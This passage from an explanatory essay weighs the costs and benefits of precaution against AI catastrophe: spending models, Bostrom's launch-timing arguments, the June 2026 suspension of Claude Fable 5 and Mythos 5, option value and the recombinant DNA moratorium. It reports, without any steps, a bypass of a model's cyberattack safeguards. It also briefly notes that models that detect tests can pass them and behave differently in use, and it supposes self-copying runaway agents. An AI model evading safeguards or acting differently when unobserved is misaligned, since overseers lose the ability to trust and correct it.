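| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
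| Years until the danger comes | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

At baseline, the model's best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The budget falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is halved, and to 5.9% if spending can never remove more than a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if one future generation as large as the present one is counted.

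Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

The zeros come from a simple condition. Spending nothing is best when

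ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger comes, and W is the most people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. At baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending worked only a fifth as well, it would be 0.6 and the best budget would be nothing. An initial risk of 0.1% instead of 1% would have the same effect.

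### Two related estimates

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also make an argument that doesn't depend on concern for future generations. They propose a US package against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life and a steep 7% annual discount rate, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

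Most of those choices are conservative. Shulman and Thornley think the package is more likely to cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would make its benefits more than five times its costs. But they offer no measurement for either that figure or the 0.1 points they assume. They justify 0.1 by arguing that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds consistent with what people know today. If the true cut were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail their test. The result is also weak evidence about AI in particular, since AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost.

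In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) do count people not yet born, at a discount. They first calculate the highest p(doom), the informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, at which a planner acting for humanity should accept an AI that would raise economic growth from 1.75 to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3% and what they regard as realistic risk aversion, that limit is 0.28%.

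That answer depends heavily on a parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people grow richer. At the preferred value of 1.5, vast wealth adds little to a comfortable life, so the planner would accept almost no risk of extinction to get it. At a value of 1, the planner would accept a 45% risk.

They also calculate that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This figure assumes the lower value of 1, and a higher value would raise it. They call this use of the standard utility function "uncharted territory" and advise caution about the results.

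### How far the estimates can be trusted

These estimates depend on how much safety a dollar buys, which nobody has measured. Jones acknowledged the gap in slides from August 2025, where he follows the value-of-life argument with "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" He assumes a figure in his model, and Shulman and Thornley assume a far more optimistic one. Their $400 billion is about 1.4% of a year's US GDP and would lower the risk by roughly 0.005 percentage points at Jones's baseline. They assume 0.1 percentage points, about twenty times as much, although across three hazards instead of one.

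Jones's baseline result also conflicts with his own value-of-life argument. According to the slides, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That costs about $85,000 per person, while the reduction in risk is worth $25,000 per person (0.25% × $10 million per life). On these inputs, the spending costs more than three times its benefit, yet the model's optimal budget totals more than a year and a half of GDP.

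The cause seems to be a mismatch of units, since the model counts ten years of the spending's effect but only one year of its cost. Counting all ten years of cost would cut the left side of the zero-spending condition from 3 to 0.3 and make the best budget at baseline zero. The figures of 15.8% and 8.1% therefore only weakly support any particular budget.

The value-of-life argument still holds because it doesn't rely on the model. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. That may well be achievable, particularly if the first and cheapest measures work best. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered. In an article by Gilson (2026)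 for Stanford's business school, Jones says he can't give an exact figure for how much should be spent, but that it is far above current spending. That weaker claim is easier to defend than the model's percentages.

The risk estimates are also uncertain. Jones uses a baseline of 1%, but he cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, with the other inputs unchanged, spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk by 1.25 percentage points. That reduction would be worth $125,000 per person, enough for the spending to pass the cost-benefit check it fails at 1%.

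But these estimates are opinions about something that has never happened. Shulman and Thornley note that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the wording of the question changed slightly. The individual estimates that Growiec and Prettner list range from below 0.01% to above 95%, extending below and above every threshold in their paper.

A smaller difficulty is that the figure of $10 million a life may not hold for large risks. Shulman and Thornley explain that regulators derive such figures from what people pay, or say they would pay, to reduce their risk of death by around 1 in 10,000. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $1,000, which many people could pay. A reduction a hundred times as large would be worth $100,000, which most people do not have. Jones's model partly allows for this, since each further dollar people give up reduces their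 well-being more than the last.

For someone deciding on an emergency measure, the most important limit of Jones's analysis is that none of his budget figures can serve as C or e. He assumes that developers will build advanced AI, and asks how much to spend over a decade on making it safer. A government can raise or lower that spending from year to year. Suspending a model or pausing its successor's training interrupts the service itself, and the cost includes any benefits it delays.

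The dollar value placed on a life does carry over to AI risk. At $10 million per life, a $5 billion suspension is worth its cost if it saves 500 lives on average. Spread over 330 million Americans, that is a cut of about 1.5 in a million in each person's chance of dying. This is a very small reduction, so a danger that could kill millions of people might justify the suspension even at a tiny probability, provided that the suspension would prevent some of the deaths.

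### A large loss without an effective measure

People misuse asymmetric loss when they use a very large L without estimating e. They go straight from "this could cost trillions" to "so we must suspend the model". In version B, the threshold depends as strongly on e as on the size of the catastrophe.

| Share of the loss that the suspension prevents | Threshold probability in version B |
|---|---|
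| 50% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.05% | 100% |

In the bottom row, a $5 billion suspension breaks even only if the official is certain of a $10 trillion disaster. The disaster is as large as in the top row, but the suspension does almost nothing about it.

One way to detect the mistake is to replace the proposed measure with a useless one of the same price. If the argument sounds just as convincing, it gave no reason to think the original measure would work. Growiec and Prettner come close to this mistake when they call current underinvestment in AI safety "colossal". They compare today's spending with what it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely, but they don't estimate how much of the risk any amount of spending would remove. Their 87.5% is the most it would be worth paying for complete removal, which may not be possible.

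Opponents of precaution make a similar mistake when they count the cost of acting (C) and leave out the loss it might prevent (L). They call a suspension an overreaction because it cost $5 billion and nothing happened. But if a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a suspension, usually nothing will happen, whether or not the decision was sound. To show that it was an overreaction, they would have to argue that the probability was lower than the official believed, the possible loss smaller or the suspension less effective.

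In the official's case, e depends on the share of agents that still rely on the developer's servers. If that share is small, the $5 billion might do more good if spent on finding the other agents. The developer's engineers may be able to estimate the share from their server logs within hours, well before anyone knows whether the loss would be $50 billion or $10 trillion.

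## Counting what the protective action itself costs

So far the official has assumed that a suspension costs $5 billion. That figure matters as much as the size of the disaster, because the threshold probability rises in proportion to the cost. If the suspension really costs $50 billion, the threshold in version B rises from 0.1% to 50 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 1%. The official, who gave the report a 1% chance of being true, would then have no reason to prefer either choice. In version A the threshold would be 200%, so even proof that the report was true could not justify suspending the model.

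The need to count the harm done by the response itself is probably the part of the nuclear lesson that applies best to AI. A badly chosen response can hurt people whatever the hazard is, even though a runaway agent has little in common with caesium in the soil. Anyone who proposes suspending an AI model and counts only the harm this would prevent makes the same mistake that Callen and McKenna accuse radiation regulators of making.

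### What goes into the figure

A rough formula for the cost of a suspension is

C = d × (V − V′) + S + R

where d is the number of days, V is what the model is worth to its users per day, V′ is what they get from the best substitute, S is the cost of switching over and back, and R is the expected cost of anything that outlasts the suspension.

People tend to forget V′, the value of what users switch to. Users who lose a model usually fall back on an older one or a competitor's, so they lose only the difference in value between the two. For the same reason, the developer's lost sales are a poor measure of the loss to society. If customers spend $1 billion with a rival instead, the developer loses $1 billion in sales, but society loses only to the extent that the rival's product is worse.

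The length of a suspension is easy to underestimate. The official's suspension costs $5 billion for 14 days, or about $357 million a day. If it runs for 140 days because nobody can agree on when to lift it, it costs $50 billion. Evacuation orders at Fukushima similarly lasted for years.

R is the hardest to estimate. Suppose the suspension has a 0.1% chance of causing a permanent loss worth $10 trillion. That adds $10 billion to C and triples the threshold in version B to 0.3%. Anyone who thinks a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion loss justifies a suspension must also count the same chance of the same loss against it. Both probabilities need some evidence, since critics of precaution can invent a disaster as easily as advocates can.

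### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government caused a real suspension of this kind. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

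Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. American users lost access just as foreign users did, and an advance estimate of C based only on the text of the order would have left out that loss.

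On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

The two sides disagree about what the bypass exposed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own older Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from competitors. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used another model, and e, the share of the loss that the suspension prevented, was close to zero.

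However, Anthropic is an interested party that ran these tests itself and had recently filed for a stock market listing. The government's side is harder to assess because officials have published little. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the commerce secretary justified the restrictions in his letter only by citing laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that he did not explain in the letter which intelligence uses the models made possible.

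Unnamed officials give the fullest account of the government's reasons in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, and that Anthropic did not take the request to fix it seriously enough. A source close to the company denied this, saying the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. If the officials were right about the workaround, the possible loss was much larger than Anthropic's tests suggest, and so was the share of it that the suspension could prevent.

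*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) measures one part of the cost by using the suspension as a natural experiment. It compares the pull requests (batches of code changes submitted to a project) that Fable 5 users and another group made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before, during and after the 19 days without the model. Since the government chose the dates, any other explanation for a difference would have to affect only Fable 5 users, start on 12 June and end on 1 July. The paper finds that having Fable 5 did not increase the work done, so V − V′ seems to have been small for these programmers.

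That fits the circumstances, since many Fable 5 users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that stayed available, and they had used Fable 5 for only three days before losing it. Withdrawing a model that people had relied on for a year would cause greater losses. The measurement covers only coding, so it doesn't show how much other users lost.

At the other extreme, Legion claimed in a lawsuit that the harm to it was "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion builds tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers. It argued that AI moves so fast that a company cannot win back ground it loses during a suspension. This might be true of some companies, but a litigant has an incentive to say so, and Legion too had the model for at most three days.

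Switching costs fell mainly on companies that had built Fable 5 into their own products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for these companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to find every tool that used the model and disable or reroute it. They might also have to check that the replacement complied with customer contracts and regulations. Nobody seems to have added up these costs.

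The June suspension also caused problems for users that continued after it ended. Before the relaunch, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. But it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic said it would work on reducing these errors.

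The suspension also took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from its users, who were looking for weaknesses in software so that somebody could fix them. If attackers had other models that were just as good for their purposes, the order may even have raised the risk slightly.

The suspension looks hard to justify on the public evidence, mainly because it probably prevented little. Its defenders can point to the improved classifier, although Anthropic might have trained one while Fable 5 was still running. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and the officials' claim about the workaround would change this conclusion if they could support it.

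### What a long delay could cost

An evacuation can kill some of the people it moves. A long delay in developing AI could also lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented. The best-known argument for counting those deaths is in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026). This is surprising, since his earlier work did much to draw attention to the danger of human extinction from AI.

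Bostrom compares AI development to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who will die within months without it. The patient may die on the table, but could also live for many more years. Bostrom thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use. A world that never builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might find cures for what kills most of them.

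His simplest model is a go/no-go choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, he assumes, everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

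(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x < 97%.

The 97% limit depends on the 1,400 years, for which there is no evidence. If a successful launch added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The 97% also depends on valuing a distant year of life as much as the next one. With the 3% discount rate that Bostrom uses in later models, it falls to about 44%.

The economist Charles Jones reached a related result in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. As in Growiec and Prettner's model, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If the AI also reduces mortality, the planner should accept a much higher total risk. This makes sense because extra years of life, unlike extra income, are the same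 kind of good as the years extinction would take away. Whether AI would lengthen lives may therefore matter more to the harm done by a delay than how much richer it would make people.

### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than people lose by waiting. Suppose the risk is 50% and each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during the year. Since a launch would have succeeded half the time, waiting lowers each person's chance of a very long life by a little over one percentage point. If safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the first year lowers the risk by 2.5 points, so waiting is worthwhile. Each later year removes less risk, and once the risk falls to about 32%, waiting is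 no longer worthwhile.

Bostrom's formula gives these results for a starting risk of 50%, without any discounting:

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The longest delays are justified when AI safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is fast, the work is soon finished. In all these cases, the risk remaining at launch is far higher than most people would accept for anything else.

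However, Bostrom suspects that safety progress would speed up once developers had a system ready to launch, because researchers could then test it and use it in their work. In a more detailed model, he assumes very rapid progress for the first weeks or months after that point and fairly fast progress for about another year, followed by a long slowdown. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it. In some scenarios, it is even best to speed up development to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

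So the case for a short late pause depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet seen. There is reason to expect one, because a system's faults are hard to find before it exists. But models are getting better at detecting tests, so researchers may learn less from the finished system than Bostrom hopes.

His figures also don't apply to a brief suspension of a single model. About 2.4 million people die in any 14 days, but we could attribute those deaths to the official's suspension only if it delayed the end of ageing by 14 days, and withdrawing one model from its customers would hardly do that.

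### Objections to Bostrom's models

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this restriction "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusion as merely what one perspective implies. Bostrom does say that the analysis supports no particular policy on its own. In a 2003 paper, he showed that when future generations also count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction.

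Even a little concern for future people changes the results a lot. In the second row of the table, launching after 8.8 years gives an average life expectancy of 774 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, which would cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

Bostrom's defenders say that most people care far more about themselves and their families than about the distant future, and that governments spend accordingly. Most budgets do fit that description, but someone who neglects future generations when setting a budget may still object strongly to a gamble that could prevent those generations from existing.

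Häggström also objects that the models leave out what people want. He suspects that few ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom considers that people care about their relatives, but he expects this to roughly cancel out, since the young want their parents to live and the old want their grandchildren to. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a step, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. The omission is serious in a comparison with surgery, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission.

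Another objection, from the online discussion of the paper, uses a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose someone offered to kill 97% of people for certain and extend the lives of the other 3% to 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 3% × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now. The offer passes the go/no-go test, although almost everyone would call it an atrocity. A 97% chance of killing everybody also passes, and it seems even worse, since the survivors of the massacre could at least have descendants.

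Bostrom replied that the test can only be used to find when life expectancy rises, and that it doesn't make such a risk acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. His critics answered that the comparison applies equally to his later models, where launching at a 32% risk would correspond to killing about a third of humanity for certain so that the rest could live longer.

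The critics have the stronger argument if the average is the only test. Jones's value-of-life argument for precaution has the same weakness. If extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, both calculations understate the case for caution.

Other critics wanted Bostrom to give more weight to ways of extending life that don't require superintelligence. He shows that the best delay gets longer if medicine lowers death rates first, but he treats this as a side case and does not estimate how likely it is. Some critics also think a badly made superintelligence could leave people in a condition worse than death, which none of his models include.

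These objections are strong reasons not to use Bostrom's percentages to decide when to launch, but they don't remove the harm from delay that he wanted people to see. If AI would save lives, delaying it for decades would kill people as surely as a botched evacuation does, and anyone who proposes an indefinite ban should estimate how many would die.

### Response costs that may be permanent

Most of the harm from the June suspension ended when access came back, or will end when Anthropic improves its classifier. A protective action may also do harm that is much harder to undo, and that harm belongs in R.

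Protective action can concentrate power. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In June, in a letter to a single company, it claimed for the first time that giving people access to an AI model is an export. The department lifted the controls after 18 days without giving up the claim. The law firm thinks the same reasoning could apply to many other companies that sell AI over the internet.

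Governments do need some such power to stop a model that really is dangerous. Even Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, in a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. The greater danger is a power with no published criteria, which officials could also use against a company they dislike. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic in March over military uses of Claude, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*. That doesn't show that the June order was a reprisal, but without stated reasons outsiders can't rule it out.

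Bostrom worries that enforcing a long pause might require a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, and that an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less public oversight. He gives no probabilities for either of these larger harms, and a two-week order is very weak evidence about them.

A careful developer could also lose its lead to a less careful one. How much of the lead it loses depends on what the measure stops. The June order kept customers from using two models, but Anthropic's researchers could keep working on the next one. A pause in training shortens the lead every day it lasts, so a 14-day pause would use up about a sixth of a three-month lead. Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. People who oppose a pause on these grounds should be able to say which competitor would catch up and why it would be less careful,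 because losing a lead to an equally careful company does little harm.

Longer pauses also risk what Bostrom calls an overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving while development stops, progress could jump when the pause ends, and people would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate systems. A pause could also become permanent by default, with each new deadline giving officials another reason to put off the launch. And if a pause comes too early and seems to have been a false alarm, people may refuse to accept a later one when they need it.

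Most of these harms leave people alive and able to correct them, though perhaps slowly and at great expense. A later government can repeal a bad law or lift a ban. Deaths and a lasting tyranny would be exceptions. This is a reason to give permanent harm from the response less weight than extinction, but not to ignore it.

Deaths are most likely where essential services depend on the model. If a hospital relied on a model to check prescriptions, or a grid operator to balance supply, suddenly withdrawing it could kill people, as the loss of medical support did in the Fukushima evacuation. In June, other Claude models stayed online, so most customers had a fallback. Suspending all of a developer's models at once would be much more dangerous, particularly if competitors could not take on the extra users.

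Such dependence could raise the official's cost from $5 billion towards $50 billion, and the official can find out about it faster than about the copying agents. The developer knows who its largest customers are, and a few hours of phone calls would show which of them run services that people's lives depend on and whether their fallbacks work.

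## Valuing a delay that buys information

The official has so far had two choices, to suspend the model for 14 days or to leave it running. A third is to take the model offline for a few days while somebody tests the report, and then decide. Thomas suggested something similar when he said that a temporary evacuation could be a good idea while the authorities worked out the risk. A short hold has option value, the extra worth of a choice that keeps later choices open while information arrives. It can therefore be worthwhile even when the hazard is too unlikely to justify the full 14-day suspension.

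### The argument from forests and wild land

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of waiting for information in decisions about developing natural land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area when nobody knows how much people will later value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, the planner can still build after waiting but can't restore what was there once it has been built over.

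The argument needs only two periods. Let B be the gain from building in the first period instead of waiting. Let X be what the building will be worth in the second period compared with leaving the land wild, which may be a negative number. Nobody knows X at the start, but everyone will know it before the second period begins. Writing E for an average over the possibilities, building at once is worth

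B + E[X]

and waiting is worth

E[max(X, 0)]

because a planner who has waited will build only if X turns out to be positive. A planner who forgets about learning would value waiting at only max(E[X], 0). The difference between the two values of waiting is the option value:

E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

The option value is never negative. Suppose B is $1 million and X is equally likely to be +$10 million or −$8 million, an average of +$1 million. Building at once is then worth $2 million. Waiting without learning is worth only $1 million, so the planner should build. Waiting with learning gives an even chance of gaining $10 million and otherwise costs nothing. It is therefore worth $5 million, and the planner should wait. The option value is the $4 million that learning adds to the value of waiting.

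A planner doesn't have to be risk-averse to value a delay that brings new information. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they care only about the average result.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes guidance on cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions for the argument for delay to hold: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. People who argue for delay usually mention the first two. The third is easier to overlook, but without it the option value is zero.

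### A three-day hold in version B

Suppose the official now knows that the report, if true, would mean version B, the $10 trillion disaster, but puts the probability that it is true at only 0.05%. That is half the 0.1% threshold, so the 14-day suspension isn't worth its $5 billion cost. The developer's engineers say they could find out whether the report is true in three days with the model offline. At $357 million a day, the hold would cost $1.07 billion.

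| Choice | Certain cost | Average further cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | None | 0.05% × $10 trillion | $5 billion |
| Suspend for 14 days | $5 billion | 0.05% × $5 trillion | $7.5 billion |
| Hold for 3 days, then suspend only if the test confirms the report | $1.07 billion | 0.05% × ($5 trillion + $5 billion) | About $3.6 billion |

The hold is the cheapest choice, although it prevents no more damage than the suspension. It saves money because the official will almost certainly learn that the report is false and can then put the model back online after three days.

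If h is the cost of the hold, and C, e, L and p mean what they did in the threshold rule, the hold beats doing nothing when

h < p × (e × L − C)

and it beats an immediate suspension when

h < (1 − p) × C

The right side of the first condition is the chance that the report is true, multiplied by the net gain from suspending if it is. Here that is about $2.5 billion, the most the official should pay for a test of this kind. The right side of the second condition is the average amount an immediate suspension would waste, almost $5 billion.

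Under these conditions, the hold beats doing nothing if the probability is above about 0.02% and an immediate suspension if it is below about 79%. An official who put the probability at 1%, ten times the threshold for suspending, should therefore still test first. At that probability, the average cost would be about $51 billion with the hold, $55 billion with an immediate suspension and $100 billion with neither. In version A, the hold is worth its cost only if the probability is above about 5%, because there is much less damage to prevent.

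### Which assumptions matter most

The calculation assumes a perfect test, which nobody has. It also assumes that the test finishes on time and that a suspension starting after the hold will still prevent half the loss. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | In the example | The hold is no better than doing nothing if |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the hold | 3 days | it lasts 7 days or more |
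| True reports that the test confirms | 100% | it confirms fewer than about 43% |
| False reports that the test wrongly confirms | 0% | it confirms more than about 29% |
| Share of the loss still preventable after the hold | 50% | the share is below about 21% |

Whether the test is perfect matters fairly little. Even if it missed half of all true reports, the hold would still be justified, because catching the other half is worth so much. Extending the hold matters more. If the engineers asked for another four days, the whole advantage would be gone, and incident investigators often need longer than they expected.

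The first table leaves out another option, which is to run the test with the model still online. If that worked just as well and the copies did no extra harm in the meantime, it would cost only about $2.5 billion on average. The $1.07 billion therefore pays for protection during the test. On these figures, taking the model offline is worthwhile only if three more days of running would cut the preventable share of the loss from 50% to below about 29%. Whether it would depends on how fast the hazard spreads while the engineers work, and a hazard that keeps spreading during the hold itself can invalidate the calculation.

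### Why expected learning doesn't always favour caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, found that expecting to learn more should make people more careful in some decisions but not in others. In his models, someone makes a first decision, receives some information, makes a second decision and only then learns the truth. He compared people who start with the same beliefs but expect better or worse information between the two decisions.

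When the first decision is all-or-nothing, someone who would already keep an option open will still do so if they expect better information, because the information is useless once they can no longer act on it. Epstein got the same result for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for roads. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land it makes sense to pave at first.

Savings are different, even though spending money is irreversible in much the same way as paving a field. Expecting better information about investment returns gives a person a reason to save more, so they can use the information later. But they will also invest more wisely with that information, which makes the future less worrying and lets them spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, or how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to a person. Expected information leads people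 to save more if their relative risk aversion is below 1, and less if it is above 1.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar condition for a case closer to regulation, a product that may prove harmful as people use more of it. The prospect of scientific progress justifies cutting back earlier only if "prudence", or how strongly people want to save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. For the most common type of utility function, this again requires relative risk aversion below 1. At Growiec and Prettner's preferred value of 1.5, a government deciding how much of a risky technology to allow might rationally be less strict now because it expects to know more later.

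*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. These exceptions matter for decisions of degree, such as how fast an industry should grow over decades, but not for the official, whose only options are to leave the model running or take it offline.

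### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists tried something like a hold in 1974. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared that a common gut bacterium might carry cancer-causing viral genes out of the laboratory. That July, eleven scientists led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that inserted DNA from animal viruses. Most other biology continued. The pause was meant to be temporary, and the letter called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

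That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. About 140 people attended, mainly scientists, and they agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Some stayed off limits, including work with the most dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the agreement into detailed rules.

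Scientists gained little new evidence about the danger during the seven-month moratorium, but they had time to work out how to sort experiments by risk and to develop the idea of using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Better evidence came later, from experiments under containment. In tests reported in 1979, bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules in stages from that year, and by the early 1980s most ordinary experiments needed few special precautions.

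So the strict rules had more option value than the moratorium. They let researchers gather evidence while containing the possible harm, and NIH then changed the rules in response to that evidence.

The pause probably did little harm, since it was short and covered only a small part of biology, though there seems to be no careful estimate. The rules that followed were a greater burden. In 1978 a Harvard team had to move its human insulin gene work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, because the work required stricter containment than the team had at home. Its competitor Genentech avoided much of this burden by using chemically synthesised DNA. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later considered the moratorium a mistake.

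People who want a pause in AI development like this example because the researchers stopped before anyone was hurt and started again when they had a plan. Sceptics reply that the biologists could stop much more easily. Most of them worked at universities on public money, which NIH could withhold, and few companies had much at stake. AI developers have investors and competitors, and their governments worry about falling behind other countries. AI may be easier to pause in one respect, because only a few companies can train the most advanced models, while many laboratories could do the early DNA experiments.

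A more serious difference is that tests of AI may be less reliable. Biologists could feed altered bacteria to mice and see whether the mice fell ill, but an AI model that detects a test could pass it and still behave differently in use. And because the DNA hazard turned out to be small, we can't learn from this case whether a voluntary pause would last, or do much good, if the danger were large.

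### Irreversible losses from precaution

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a rule for regulators based on option value, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, when a harm can't be undone and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. He also proposes a separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators should take special care against the worst outcomes.

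The two principles lead to different actions. Under the first, the official might choose the three-day hold because it leaves the choice open until the engineers report. The second could support a suspension even if no further information were coming, for the reasons given in the threshold calculation. An advocate who relies on the second shouldn't describe the suspension as "just buying time".

Sunstein also points out that a precaution can itself commit resources permanently. A government that makes industry replace its power stations can't recover the money if climate change turns out milder than expected. The OECD makes the same point about equipment that has only one use, such as fishing fleets. Precautions against AI risk might also do irreversible harm, if a company goes bankrupt during a suspension or people die during a long delay whom AI would have saved. Option value therefore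 also counts in favour of waiting before imposing such a measure.

The official therefore has to compare how much each choice rules out and judge whether useful information will arrive in time. Showing that one side of the decision is irreversible is not enough. A three-day hold rules out very little, but an indefinite ban may rule out a great deal, especially if the specialist teams break up and the political will to lift the ban never appears.

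People sometimes use the word "irreversible" when they mean the value of staying flexible, and sometimes when they mean that something unique would be lost. In *Irreversibility* (2010), Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. A species or a human life may deserve a high value because nothing can replace it, but that value belongs in L, the size of the loss. The value of staying flexible, called option value, is separate and depends on what people expect to learn. If no information is coming, someone who raises L because the loss is permanent and then adds more for irreversibility has counted the permanence twice.

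### Slower adoption when there is no way back

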